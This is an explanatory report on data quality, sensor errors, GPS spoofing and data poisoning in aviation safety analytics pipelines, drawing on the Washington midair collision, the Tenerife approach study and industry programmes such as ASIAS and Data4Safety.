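# Data quality and poisoning risks in the data collected for AI safety analytics

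## How safety data is collected and how it goes wrong

Aviation safety analytics is the study of data from everyday flights to find hazards before they cause an accident. Airlines download recordings from their aircraft, pilots and mechanics write reports about things that went wrong or nearly did, and air traffic and weather services record where aircraft flew and in what conditions. Software searches this material for risky patterns. A safety-analytics pipeline is the whole process of collecting, cleaning and analysing the data and giving people warnings or risk estimates. Machine learning does a growing share of this work.

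Flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from ordinary flights, is a long-established part of that work. Americans call it FOQA (flight operations quality assurance). The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to set upper and lower limits on recorded values and pick out the "exceedances", such as a landing approach flown too fast. Only about 4% of flights contain one, according to Nichanian and colleagues (2025), and airlines leave most of the other data unused. Machine learning can find combinations of values in that unused data that no single limit would catch.

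The pipeline depends more on its records when software computes limits from past flights, or learns from them what a normal approach looks like. A bad batch of data then shifts the standard for every later flight. When an engineer sets a limit by hand, bad data can still produce false exceedances or hide real ones, but the limit doesn't change. Such errors can enter as early as collection, which covers everything from the sensor or the person reporting to the first stored record, and they carry through the rest of the pipeline.

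### One approach, four records

Near runway 07 at Tenerife South, in the Canary Islands, a nearby volcano can make the headwind increase rapidly, up to 40 knots, over the last three nautical miles of the approach. An Airbus A320 descending through this wind gains lift and energy just when the crew want to lose height and speed steadily, and it drifts off its planned path. Nichanian and colleagues analysed 1,332 approaches to this runway, all by one airline's A320s between January 2018 and July 2022.

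The first record of such a flight comes from the quick access recorder, a unit on the aircraft whose contents the airline downloads for monitoring. Flight recorders log airspeed, acceleration, pitch and roll, the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces and the state of systems such as hydraulics and fuel. They sample these values at different rates, so analysts have to align them first. The Tenerife researchers did this by interpolating every value at 25-foot steps over the last 1,000 feet of height. The recordings had no headwind value, so the researchers computed it by subtracting ground speed from true airspeed. A five-knot error in either speed therefore becomes a five-knot error in the headwind. They also computed how far the airspeed was from the target approach speed.

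The second record is the position broadcast. Under a system called ADS-B, an aircraft regularly transmits its own position by radio, and receivers on the ground log the messages. *Modeling and Detecting Anomalous Safety Events in Approach Flights Using ADS-B Data* (Bonifazi, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used such logs to look for safety events on approach. The logs let an analyst study many airlines' flights without asking any of them for recorder data. But the aircraft usually takes its position from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS), so a false satellite signal can produce a false track that looks ordinary in the log.

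The third source is the airport's routine weather report, the METAR. It describes conditions at the airfield at one moment, and the next report is often half an hour or more away. An accurate METAR can therefore be wrong about the wind that the A320 met twelve minutes later, which matters a great deal for sudden wind changes near the ground.

The fourth record, the pilot's incident report, is the only one that can explain why the crew acted as they did, but it exists only if somebody writes it. Rowan Powel's slides, *AI and Data 4 Safety*, describe how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles these reports. Staff encode each report using a standard list of categories, allocate it to experts, update it if more information arrives, and store it in EASA's own database and a central European one. The slides also suggest that the account of the event may change at each stage, as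 the airline's safety department and then the authority's staff, or the software either of them uses, turn the narrative into codes.

The pipeline now has to join the four records, and the obvious key is flight number, date and time. *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations* (Stephens and Oza, 2025) summarises a 2024 panel at which aviation specialists noted that this key is often missing, so nobody can match a recording to the pilot's report of the same flight. Sometimes the key exists but the airline's rules forbid its use. Airlines have a decent reason for both obstacles, since they remove identifying details to protect the people who report. The National Academies also point out that different recorders may use different units. A mistake in joining the records can attach the wrong hour's weather to a flight, or put one airline's speeds on another's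 scale, even when every source record is correct.

When different records of a flight are joined successfully, analysts get something close to an account of what happened. *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* describes how the main American data-sharing programme combines recordings, written reports and radar data into one synthetic "threaded track" for the whole route.

A model then analyzes the joined data. In one common design, analysts label each past approach as stable or unstable by the airline's criteria, and the software learns which earlier readings tend to precede an unstable one. Other designs use no labels. The Tenerife researchers had an algorithm sort the headwind profiles into 16 groups by similarity, then picked out the three groups in which the headwind rose by at least 15 knots within about 250 feet of descent. Both kinds of design produce a short list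 of flights or places that deserve a closer look.

### Pipelines in use in 2025 and 2026

Several large organisations run pipelines of this kind. Delta Air Lines runs several models on safety reports every day, according to IATA's *Key Takeaways* (2026), the airline trade association's notes from a February webinar. The models sort reports into Delta's own categories, summarise the narratives, remove personal details and flag elevated risks or trends. LATAM, the South American airline group, combines crew, weather, aircraft-sensor and flight data and sends pilots short personalised alerts before departure. IATA collects data from more than 347 organisations, combines it with weather, airport and worldwide ADS-B records, and uses AI to classify the incident reports its members share.

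In the United States, more than 200 operators contribute to ASIAS, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched in 2007. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes a rebuilt version, ASIAS 3.0, and a related platform for the agency's staff. Both use machine learning to merge flight recordings with voluntary reports and search for anomalies.

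Europe's counterpart is Data4Safety, a voluntary partnership led by EASA. It had 59 member organisations by October 2024, when EASA (2024) listed safety reports, airline flight data, air traffic data and weather data among its inputs. Kinders (2025), in *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)*, showed the programme moving from development to regular operation from 2026 and estimated that its first fourteen airlines flew about 1,935 commercial aircraft, compared with 6,623 in EASA's member states. That is wide coverage for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves out most of the fleet, and the airlines outside the scheme may fly differently.

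Small differences in event rates matter a lot in these systems. *Demo Sessions* (Kinders, 2025) presents a Data4Safety study of approach paths that gives average risk levels of 5.7, 10.5 and 6.1 events per 1,000 approaches. The lowest and highest differ by less than five events per 1,000, so false or missing records amounting to half a percent of the total could create or hide a gap of that size.

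The FAA stresses that its tools support safety experts and do not make safety decisions automatically. An expert who reviews a flight can dismiss a false warning caused by bad data. Expert review offers less protection when bad data suppresses a true warning, because the flight then stays among the many that no expert examines.

### Error, absence and manipulation

Random error scatters readings around the true value. One airspeed reading may be a knot too high and the next a knot too low, so the errors tend to cancel in an average. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so four times the data halves the uncertainty.

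A systematic error shifts many records in the same direction. If the airspeed readings of a whole fleet run three knots high, the average over 10,000 approaches also runs three knots high, and the size of the sample makes the wrong figure look precise. Collecting more of the same data does not reduce the error, which is the main reason very large datasets protect against error less than their size suggests.

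Missing data does harm when the gaps follow a pattern. If a recorder loses one flight in fifty at random, the analysis suffers little. The harm is greater when the missing flights have something in common, as they do when crews tend not to report a certain kind of event, which is one form of under-reporting. Analysts also create gaps. The Tenerife researchers removed a handful of approaches that ended in a go-around, where the crew break off the landing and climb away. That suits a study of wind profiles down to the runway, but crews go around because something is wrong, so a model of normal approaches trained on such a dataset would have no examples of some of the worst approaches.

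Manipulation means that somebody deliberately alters, invents or deletes records, and the result can look like any of the other faults. A forger can add noise, shift every value by three knots or delete inconvenient flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), the report of an industry forum in Brussels, classes delayed, corrupted, incomplete and inconsistent data as pipeline integrity problems and lists data poisoning under cybersecurity. This makes sense as a way to divide work between departments, but an analyst who finds a strange batch of records usually does not know yet which department should handle it.

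Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or altered records into the data from which a model learns or an analyst draws conclusions. Input manipulation changes the data that a finished model receives in use, without affecting its training. In the Tenerife case, a poisoner would add false approaches to the airline's archive, and the model would then misjudge later flights whose own data was sound. Someone manipulating inputs would instead change the readings of one flight, and the model would handle all others as before. After poisoning, engineers must find the false records and retrain the model without them. Input manipulation requires them to correct the affected readings and close the route the attacker used.

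The distinction between misleading a model in use and corrupting its training data is less clear when the model keeps learning. Powel writes that EASA's tools for processing reports will be continuously retrained based on user feedback. Retraining makes sense because aircraft, procedures and reporting habits change. But a false report that misleads the model in use can become part of its training data a few months later, particularly if a busy staff member accepted the software's suggestion without much thought.

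In security engineering, integrity means assurance that nobody has changed a record since its creation. Cryptographic signatures and hashes can provide that assurance, but they cannot show that the record is accurate. If a faulty sensor reads 150 knots when the aircraft is flying at 140, a signed, unaltered record preserves the error. An engineer who discovers the fault and subtracts ten knots makes the record more accurate by changing it. In the archive, this correction is distinguished from a forgery by its provenance, the documentation of where a record came from and every step it has passed through.

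### What one percent of false records can do

A simple formula, the contamination model, describes how false records affect an analysis:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of the genuine records, Q is the distribution of the false ones, and ε is the share of the data that is false. P′ is the mixture that the analyst actually has. If the genuine records have mean m_P and the false ones mean m_Q, the mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)m_P + εm_Q, so the false records shift it by

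ε(m_Q − m_P)

How far false records shift a result depends on their share of the data and how far they lie from the real records. A larger archive therefore gives no protection if the false share stays the same. Intent does not matter either, so a miscalibrated batch has exactly the same effect as a forged one with the same numbers.

In an invented but realistic case, an airline's past approaches deviate from the target speed by 2 knots on average, with a standard deviation of 4 knots. The airline sets its alarm at the mean plus three standard deviations, which is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 knots. False records whose deviations average 40 knots, with the same standard deviation, then replace 1% of the archive.

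The mean hardly changes. It rises by 0.01 × (40 − 2) = 0.38 knots, to 2.38. The damage comes through the standard deviation, because distances from the mean enter it squared. The variance of the mixture is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)(m_Q − m_P)² = 16 + 0.0099 × 1,444 ≈ 30.3

and its square root is about 5.5 knots. The software therefore puts the new alarm at 2.38 + 3 × 5.5, or about 18.9 knots. A real approach with a 16-knot deviation, which would have triggered the old alarm, now passes unseen. If the genuine deviations follow a bell curve, roughly one genuine approach in 740 lies above 14 knots and only about one in 80,000 lies above 18.9. The alarm has practically stopped working, and 99% of the data is still correct.

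An analyst can undo an attack this crude by running the alarm over the archive itself. Nearly all the false records lie far above even the raised limit, so the analyst would see an odd cluster near 40 knots, remove it and get the 14-knot limit back. This check fails when the share of false records is larger. At 10%, the false records raise the standard deviation to about 12 knots and the limit to 42 knots, so around seven in ten of them fall below the limit.

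### Robust statistics and their limits

Statisticians have long handled this by replacing the mean and the standard deviation with measures that extreme values cannot shift very far. The median, the middle value when all are in order, replaces the mean. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, replaces the standard deviation. It is the median of the records' distances from the overall median, whether they fall above or below it. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data.

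A false record affects the median and the scaled MAD only through which side of the middle it falls on, so a false value of 40 knots has the same effect as one of 4,000. In the 1% example, the median moves from 2 to about 2.05 knots and the scaled MAD from 4 to about 4.05. The alarm level is then about 14.2 knots, and the real 16-knot deviation triggers the alarm. The table gives the alarm level, in knots, for this case and three others.

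| Records in the archive | Mean plus 3 standard deviations | Median plus 3 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 1% false, mean 40 knots | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| 10% false, mean 40 knots | 42.0 | 16.3 |
| 10% false, mean 10 knots | 16.8 | 15.8 |

With 10% contamination, the robust alarm's threshold rises to 16.3 knots, so it misses the 16-knot flight. It is still usable, though, while the ordinary alarm has become useless. In principle, as long as extreme values make up less than half of the data, they can shift the median and the MAD only by a limited amount, however extreme they are.

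In the last row, the false records centre on 10 knots, a value that about 2% of genuine approaches exceed, and most of them look like slightly fast but ordinary flights. The robust method loses most of its advantage against these records. Its alarm threshold moves to 15.8 knots, compared with 16.8 for the ordinary method, and both miss a real deviation of 15 knots. Robust statistics limit the influence of values that lie far out, but they can't distinguish false records from true ones in the same range. An attacker would have to plant a great many of these inconspicuous records to do real damage, since 1% would raise the ordinary method's threshold only to about 14.3 knots.

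Other manipulations don't add unusual values to the data. A forger can leave every speed unchanged and switch the label on unstable approaches from 1 to 0, which trains the model to treat them as normal. A forger can also delete the few flights above 14 knots, which barely changes the median or the MAD but removes the examples from which a model could have learned to recognize dangerous flights.

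Deleting extreme values as probable errors, which goes a step further than using the median, risks discarding real events. In safety work, these may be the most valuable records in the archive. Powel similarly argues that automated tools for coding incident reports may lose the details that matter when they smooth the data, because serious accidents are improbable events that involve unusual circumstances or unusual combinations of familiar ones. An analyst can't tell from the number alone whether a 40-knot deviation reflects a broken sensor, a forgery or the most dangerous approach of the year.

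Resolving a doubt about flight recorder data takes a second source, such as the ADS-B track, the weather report or the crew's account. How useful that source is depends on where its data comes from. The recorder and the ADS-B broadcast may both get ground speed from the same satellite receiver, in which case their agreement proves very little.

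## Flight recorder data: errors without an attacker

A flight recorder stores measurements such as height and speed as a stream of bits, which software on the ground converts back into feet and knots. One mistake in that conversion can put the same kind of error into the data from thousands of flights.

### From air pressure to a database row

Aircraft, for example, usually derive altitude from air pressure. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the steps for an Army helicopter, the Sikorsky UH-60L. Probes on the cockpit roof sense the outside pressure. A transducer converts that pressure to an altitude using a standard model of the atmosphere, and a second unit turns the result into a data stream, which the recorder stores.

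Sampling and encoding both lose detail. The recorder keeps a value only at fixed intervals, and encoding rounds each value to a whole number of steps. These steps can be large. For example, the helicopter's transponder, which reports altitude to air traffic control, receives altitude in steps of 100 feet.

To read the recording, the ground software needs a table, often called a data frame layout, that lists the bits, step size and unit for each parameter. The table is usually a separate file. If an airline uses one aircraft's table for a sister aircraft with slightly different equipment, the software still produces numbers, and many of them look reasonable.

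The software then converts units and puts all parameters on one clock. The helicopter's recorder stored no clock time, by design, so investigators aligned its data with the airliner's by matching the impact in both recordings. To line up the flight data with the cockpit voices, they needed a parameter that marks each press of the radio transmit button. The recorder's documentation lists this parameter, but the parameter contained no data, and the Army had no recurring check that would have found the gap.

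The last step is event detection, in which software compares the finished values with limits.

### How a wrong factor or a slow rate changes the count

Suppose a recorder records descent rate in steps of 4 feet per minute, and the airline's limit near the ground is 1,000 feet per minute. A normal descent at 920 is stored as 230. If the table wrongly gives the step as 4.4, the software computes 1,012 and logs an event that never happened. If the table gives 3.6, a descent at 1,080, stored as 270, comes out at 972 and the software misses the event.

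The same error affects every flight of that aircraft. It is hard to notice in level flight because zero multiplied by the wrong factor is still zero. The error grows with the value, so it does the most damage near the limits.

A slow sampling rate does a different kind of harm, because short events can fall between samples. In a hard landing, for example, the acceleration might rise smoothly from 1.0 g to 1.9 g and fall back within a fifth of a second. If the airline's limit is 1.8 g, the acceleration stays above it for only about 0.06 seconds, and the recording shows an event only if a sample falls within that time.

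| Samples per second | Chance that the recording shows the event |
|---|---|
| 16 | 97% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 6% |

Interpolating between the samples afterwards does not recover the peak. Thinning the data to save storage or computing time has the same effect as recording at a low rate. Rates of about one sample a second are common in archives. *Complete data pipeline description and ML solution* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022) gives this rate for the airline recordings in SafeOPS, a European research project on predicting go-arounds.

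Coarse encoding can also create false events. If a recorder rounds altitude to the nearest 100 feet, a helicopter descending slowly can register 300 feet one second and 200 the next, which looks like a descent of 6,000 feet per minute.

### The altitude error in the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a UH-60L helicopter on a training flight and a PSA Airlines CRJ700 regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was following a charted route with a ceiling of 200 feet at that point, but the collision happened at 278 feet.

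Investigators found two faults in the helicopter's recorded altitude. The first was that the recorder labelled pressure altitude as "barometric altitude". Pressure altitude assumes a standard sea-level pressure of 29.92 inches of mercury, whatever the local pressure. The local pressure that night was 29.90 inches, so the wrong label caused an error of only about 20 feet. If the local pressure had been half an inch from the standard, the same mistake would have caused an error of nearly 500 feet.

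The second fault was larger. After investigators corrected for local pressure, the helicopter's pressure-based altitude at impact was still about 100 feet lower than the other readings. They could check it against the helicopter's radio altitude, which it measured by bouncing radio waves off the surface. Over the tidal Potomac, radio altitude is practically the height above sea level. The two aircraft's radio altitudes at impact agreed to within 10 feet. The corrected pressure-based altitude was also 80 to 100 feet too low at the places where the helicopter had taken off and landed earlier that evening.

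The NTSB then examined data from other helicopters of the same battalion. On one regular mission, the pilots of three UH-60Ls wore cameras that filmed the altimeters, and all three aircraft showed barometric readings below the true altitude. Part of the reason is the rotor, which pushes air down past the pressure probes and raises the pressure there, so the altimeter reads low. The wing-like mounts for external fuel tanks, which the accident helicopter carried, make the error larger at normal flying speeds. The Army estimated each contribution for the test day at 100 knots, in feet:

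| Source of error | With tank mounts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument error | 20–45 | 20–45 |
| Airflow around the probes | 50 | 7 |
| Temperature correction | 36 | 36 |
| Sum | 106–131 | 63–88 |

The temperature error varies from day to day, so the sums do not apply exactly to the night of the accident, but they show how an altimeter can be off by 100 feet even when every component meets its specification. Ground checks would not have found the airflow error, because mechanics and pilots do them with the rotor stopped.

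The NTSB concluded that the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet too low and believed they were under the ceiling. When the helicopter was at 278 feet, their altimeter would have shown about 178. The route left no room for such an error, because even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath to runway 33, with even less separation farther out over the river.

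The altimeter was only one of several causes. The NTSB's list of causes begins with the FAA's placement of the route near a runway approach, the failure to review routes and data, and the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also includes the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

The recorder stored roughly the altitude that the instructor's altimeter displayed, so if the Army had checked its flights against a 200-foot limit using corrected barometric altitude, a helicopter at 278 feet would have passed as compliant. Comparing it with the rest of the battalion would not have helped much, because the other helicopters' altimeters read low too. The same recording contained both radio and barometric altitude, and subtracting the barometric value from the radio value over the river would have exposed the error.

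Nobody made that comparison routinely. The Army used UH-60 recordings only for maintenance. Defense Department policy required a flight data monitoring programme, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it.

The NTSB recommended that the Army verify its recorded data at least every 18 months, the interval the FAA already advises for civil operators. Such a check should reveal an empty parameter or a wrong label, but it will reveal an altimeter error like this one only if somebody compares the readings in flight.

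### What other records had already shown

Radar had recorded close encounters between airliners and helicopters near Reagan National for years. Analysts at ASIAS, the American data-sharing programme, reviewed 944,179 commercial operations at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 events, about 390 a month, in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Many of the encounters may have been within the rules, since the radar data does not show whether the pilots had agreed to keep each other in sight. But the FAA did not routinely combine such proximity data for analysis, so there was no running total of these encounters.

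A second set of records came from airliners' collision-avoidance systems. These systems issue a traffic advisory when another aircraft is close and a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, when a collision threatens. From 2021 through 2024, airline recordings showed 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters near the airport, but only 78 resolution advisories.

The gap between those numbers is partly because the system suppresses resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, to avoid nuisance alerts. Airliners crossed the helicopter route below that height, so resolution advisories could not be used to detect the risk there. ASIAS did identify some risk from advisories near two bridges farther from the airport. Reagan National's overall rate of resolution advisories looked better than average, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide,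 and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

Traffic advisories continue at low heights near the runway, where resolution advisories stop, but many aircraft do not record them. Nearly all flights in ASIAS record resolution advisories, while only about 42% record traffic advisories. At Reagan National, about half of the commercial aircraft were not set up to record traffic advisories. If those aircraft met helicopters as often as the others did, the real number of traffic advisories was above 10,000.

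Flight tracks show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights between January 2024 and January 2025 exceeded the published altitude limit at some point on the section of the route where the collision happened. The true number may be higher. Air traffic control radar gets an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, and the UH-60L's transponder takes it from the right-hand altimeter, the instrument whose low reading the investigation reconstructed. Some Army flights that appear just under the limit may therefore have been above it.

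### What cleaning changes

Cleaning should catch faulty records before analysis, but it also alters good ones. In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they cleaned a small dataset. They recorded 38 hours and 18 minutes of flying on two light aircraft types, the DA40 and the Cessna 172, to test how well language models predict an aircraft's next position and attitude.

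They first aligned the sensors to the satellite clock and reduced 20 samples a second to 10. When the air-data computer dropped out for more than 0.8 seconds, they repeated the last good value until the signal returned. This keeps the table complete but can distort the recorded motion. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses 35 feet in a three-second gap, but the cleaned record shows level flight and then a 35-foot drop in a tenth of a second, an impossible 21,000 feet per minute.

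Wu and colleagues then discarded moments when satellite geometry was poor or the inertial sensors deviated by more than 2.5 standard deviations. This removed 1.7% of the data, or about 39 minutes. If the deviations of good readings followed a bell curve, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would remove about 1.2% of them. Some of the discarded data was therefore probably sound, and was likely recorded during abrupt manoeuvres.

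Missing labels were a bigger gap, as 45% of the data had no label for the phase of flight, such as climb, downwind leg or final approach. Event detection depends on these labels, because a descent rate that is normal at 5,000 feet is alarming just before landing. The researchers filled the gaps with rules, refined the boundaries between phases with a learning algorithm and had experts check the results. They report an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A score that high suggests the labels are consistent, but people and software that follow the same rules can also make the same mistake.

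The SafeOPS team faced a harder version of the task because it had to combine three sources with different sampling rates. Its airline recordings had about one sample a second, its ADS-B position logs about one every ten seconds, and its weather reports one every half hour. The team wanted to predict go-arounds at Munich and Frankfurt when an aircraft was still four nautical miles from the runway, using its speed and position at every half mile before that point. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 0.4 nautical miles between ADS-B samples, so each half-mile value is based on one or two real observations.

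Go-arounds also need labels, and Hernández and colleagues describe two ways to check those labels. Analysts look at the flight path of each detected go-around, which exposes false detections but not missed go-arounds. They also compare the total with the average that controllers know from experience. This comparison would reveal a large shortfall, but it wouldn't identify the flights the software had missed.

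### Filters and rare flights

The same pipeline treats negative altitudes as obvious sensor faults and either deletes them or replaces them with interpolated values. But at an airfield 50 feet above sea level, an altimeter that reads 100 feet low shows −50 feet on the ground. Such readings would have been useful evidence in the Washington helicopter's case. A filter would have removed them but left the same 100-foot error at 278 feet, where it looked normal.

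PilotBench shows more directly how cleaning can remove unusual flying. Its final quality check deleted low-quality segments and those that broke the limits in the aircraft's handbook. This suits a benchmark that scores models partly on staying within those limits, but a safety model trained on the same data would have hardly any examples of an aircraft outside them. Wu and colleagues do not report how many segments this step removed, or how many of those accurately recorded a pilot flying outside the limits.

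A low overall discard rate is little evidence that a filter has kept the dangerous flights. If an archive of 10,000 flights contains 20 dangerous ones, a filter that discards 170 flights has a discard rate of 1.7% whether it removes none of the dangerous flights or all 20.

Marking doubtful records is safer than deleting them. Analysts can then see whether they cluster on one aircraft, which suggests a sensor fault, or on one approach across many aircraft, which suggests a real hazard. SafeOPS kept this option open by storing the raw data separately and never overwriting it with processed versions. Keeping everything takes more storage, and somebody has to find time to look at the marked flights.

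### Operators and aircraft outside the pool

Filtering cannot make up for flights missing from the database. The recorder data in SafeOPS came from two airlines, Iberia and Pegasus, and covered less than two years of flights on their own networks. PilotBench uses ten days of training flights, mostly around one circuit pattern. A model built on either dataset may work well for similar flights, but the same data can't be used to test how it would perform on different ones.

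ASIAS is far broader, and by 2024 its participants included 45 airlines, more than 150 general aviation organisations and 15 that fly helicopters or other rotorcraft. But military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the Washington routes in the 13 months up to the collision, and the Army neither pooled its flight data nor analysed it for safety. The airlines' recordings therefore covered only the airliner's side of most encounters with helicopters. The controllers' union had data-sharing agreements with 35 airlines but none with a military operator.

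Even when an airliner recorded an alert, analysts often could not tell which aircraft had caused it. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined 366 resolution advisories within ten nautical miles of the airport and confidently identified the other aircraft in 123. Of these, 56 involved helicopters, nearly all of them police or medical, although most of the local helicopter traffic was military. Low-flying Army helicopters may have set off few resolution advisories because of the height cut-off, or they may have been involved in some of the 243 cases without a firm identification.

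ADS-B logs, another common source, also have no record of the accident helicopter after April 2023. Its transponder had the wrong settings, probably since it was installed that month. The NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the airliner could not receive ADS-B. But anyone who studied traffic around the airport from ADS-B logs alone would have missed that helicopter's flights for almost two years.

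## False satellite positions in aircraft tracking data

An ADS-B log can also show an aircraft somewhere it never was, because the position an aircraft broadcasts usually comes from satellite navigation (GNSS), which can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, and the receiver usually stops giving a position. Spoofing substitutes counterfeit signals, and the receiver may keep calculating a position, altitude and time that are all wrong.

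### How one false signal reaches several records

An aircraft's GPS receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) describes an effective method, in which an attacker broadcasts noise that drowns out the real signals and adds counterfeit ones a little stronger than the noise. The receiver then finds only the counterfeit signals.

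The integrity check built into aviation receivers recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one satellite is faulty, the calculation without it fits the signals much better than the others do, which exposes the fault. But if every signal is counterfeit and they all agree, leaving one out doesn't improve the fit, so the receiver can report a false position as highly reliable.

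Many aircraft systems use the position from the satellite receiver. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, lists the autopilot, the flight management computer, the inertial navigation system, the terrain warning system and the ADS-B transponder among them. Some systems compare the satellite data with other sensors, but engineers designed these comparisons for failed signals, and nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Other systems check little or nothing. Many functions also take the date and time from the receiver without checking them.

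ADS-B is especially exposed because it has no alternative source of position. A crew may notice the problem and navigate correctly by radio beacons, but the aircraft still broadcasts the false position. The flight recorder also stores values from the same satellite receiver. One cockpit photograph in OPSGROUP's report shows an A320 cruising over Iraq with a ground speed of zero. The Tenerife researchers calculated headwind by subtracting ground speed from true airspeed. If the A320's true airspeed were 450 knots, that method would give an absurd headwind of 450 knots. An error of 30 knots would be harder to notice because it would look like a strong but real wind.

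Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations, used to be independent of satellite data. Many units built since about 2010 use satellite data to correct their drift, so spoofing can affect them too. They usually also keep a second position calculated without satellite data, which drifts slowly. A false position can also make the flight management computer reject good data. The computer looks up nearby radio beacons in a table, and if it places the aircraft 200 miles from its true position, it rejects the beacons that are actually nearby as too distant.

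The table shows which records spoofing can affect, and a comparison for each that does not depend on the aircraft's satellite receiver.

| Record | Possible effect of spoofing | Independent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B track | Aircraft appears elsewhere | Radar |
| Satellite altitude | Too high or too low | Pressure altitude |
| Ground speed and wind | Wrong values | Purely inertial speed |
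| Terrain warnings | False or missing | Radio altitude |
| Date and time | Shifted into the past or future | Reception time on the ground |

Suppose a spoofer makes an airliner cruising at 36,000 feet appear to be at Beirut airport. The ADS-B log and the flight recorder both show the false position, and the terrain warning system may sound a pull-up warning. An analyst who compares these three records will find that they agree, but only because they all come from the same false signal. The recorded pressure altitude is still 36,000 feet, which is enough to expose the error.

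A false time causes problems when analysts join the records. If the recording has the wrong year, the software may find no match.

### False terrain warnings

The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the ground ahead. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations Leading to Communication / Navigation* (2026), a safety bulletin from July, lists false "PULL UP" alerts during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The aircraft gives terrain alerts priority over traffic alerts, so such a climb is particularly risky in busy airspace.

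One control centre told OPSGROUP that its controllers filed 2,021 reports of satellite interference from January to July 2024, and that it classified 595 of them as spoofing. The reports included 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs.

Terrain warnings are among the most serious events that flight data monitoring counts. Spoofing adds false warnings on routes near conflict zones, and if software ranks routes by the number of warnings, analysts may look for a terrain hazard that does not exist. In cruise, an analyst can quickly identify a false warning from the pressure altitude. On approach, the aircraft is close to the ground, so the analyst needs the radio altitude and the descent path to tell a false warning from a real one. Deleting every terrain warning from a known spoofing area would also delete the real ones.

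Spoofing can also delay or prevent terrain warnings. The warning system's look-ahead function may stop working afterward, and a crew approaching high ground then gets a later warning from the basic radio-altitude mode or, in some situations, no warning. The absence of a terrain warning is therefore weak evidence that a flight in these areas was safe.

OPSGROUP explains how the effects of spoofing may continue long after the aircraft has left the area. Each satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, and the receiver stores this data with a time stamp. A spoofer may supply false orbits for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time stamp a few hours in the future. When the aircraft flies out of range, the receiver picks up the real satellites overhead and seems to recover. When the other satellites rise an hour or more later, the receiver keeps their false orbits because the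 time stamp is later than that of the real data, and its positions deteriorate again.

OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case. It would explain why a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 encountered spoofing early on and then had an erratic track for the rest of the journey. Removing the data recorded inside a spoofing area may therefore leave false positions later in the same flight.

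### What the spoofers want

OPSGROUP found no targeted attack on a civil aircraft. States carry out nearly all the spoofing, mostly as part of regional conflicts. Many of the false tracks are consistent with a defence against drones and missiles. For example, some consumer drones land automatically when they detect that they are at an airport, so a false airport position can bring them down.

In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025 Detected with Automatic Dependent Surveillance*, Lo, Liu and colleagues used ADS-B logs to compare false tracks in several regions. In Russia, airliners appeared to follow circles and other shapes 2 to 11 kilometres across. Near Smolensk, they seemed to move at about 200 km/h, close to the 185 km/h cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone. On the border between India and Pakistan, the circles were about 300 metres wide and the speed was about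 110 km/h. Most of the circles in Myanmar were under 200 metres wide, and aircraft seemed to move at 70 km/h in the only one with a reported speed. The Stanford researchers infer that the Russian spoofers are targeting cruise missiles or large drones, and that those in Myanmar are targeting small commercial drones like the ones the junta's opponents fly. This is a reasonable guess, but the tracks alone can't confirm it.

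The spoofer deliberately manipulates the receiver's input, but the false records in an airline's archive are a side effect. Analysts can find them more easily than records forged to deceive a model, because somebody who wants to bring down a drone has no reason to give an airliner a believable track. Most detection methods depend on the false tracks being implausible, such as one that shows an airliner flying from Europe to Asia at 200 km/h.

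### How much data is affected

The longest series of figures comes from IATA's Flight Data eXchange, where more than 300 operators pool their flight data. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure was provisional in February, when IATA still expected some late data. The figures come from the aircraft themselves rather than from pilots' reports, which become less frequent as crews get used to spoofing.

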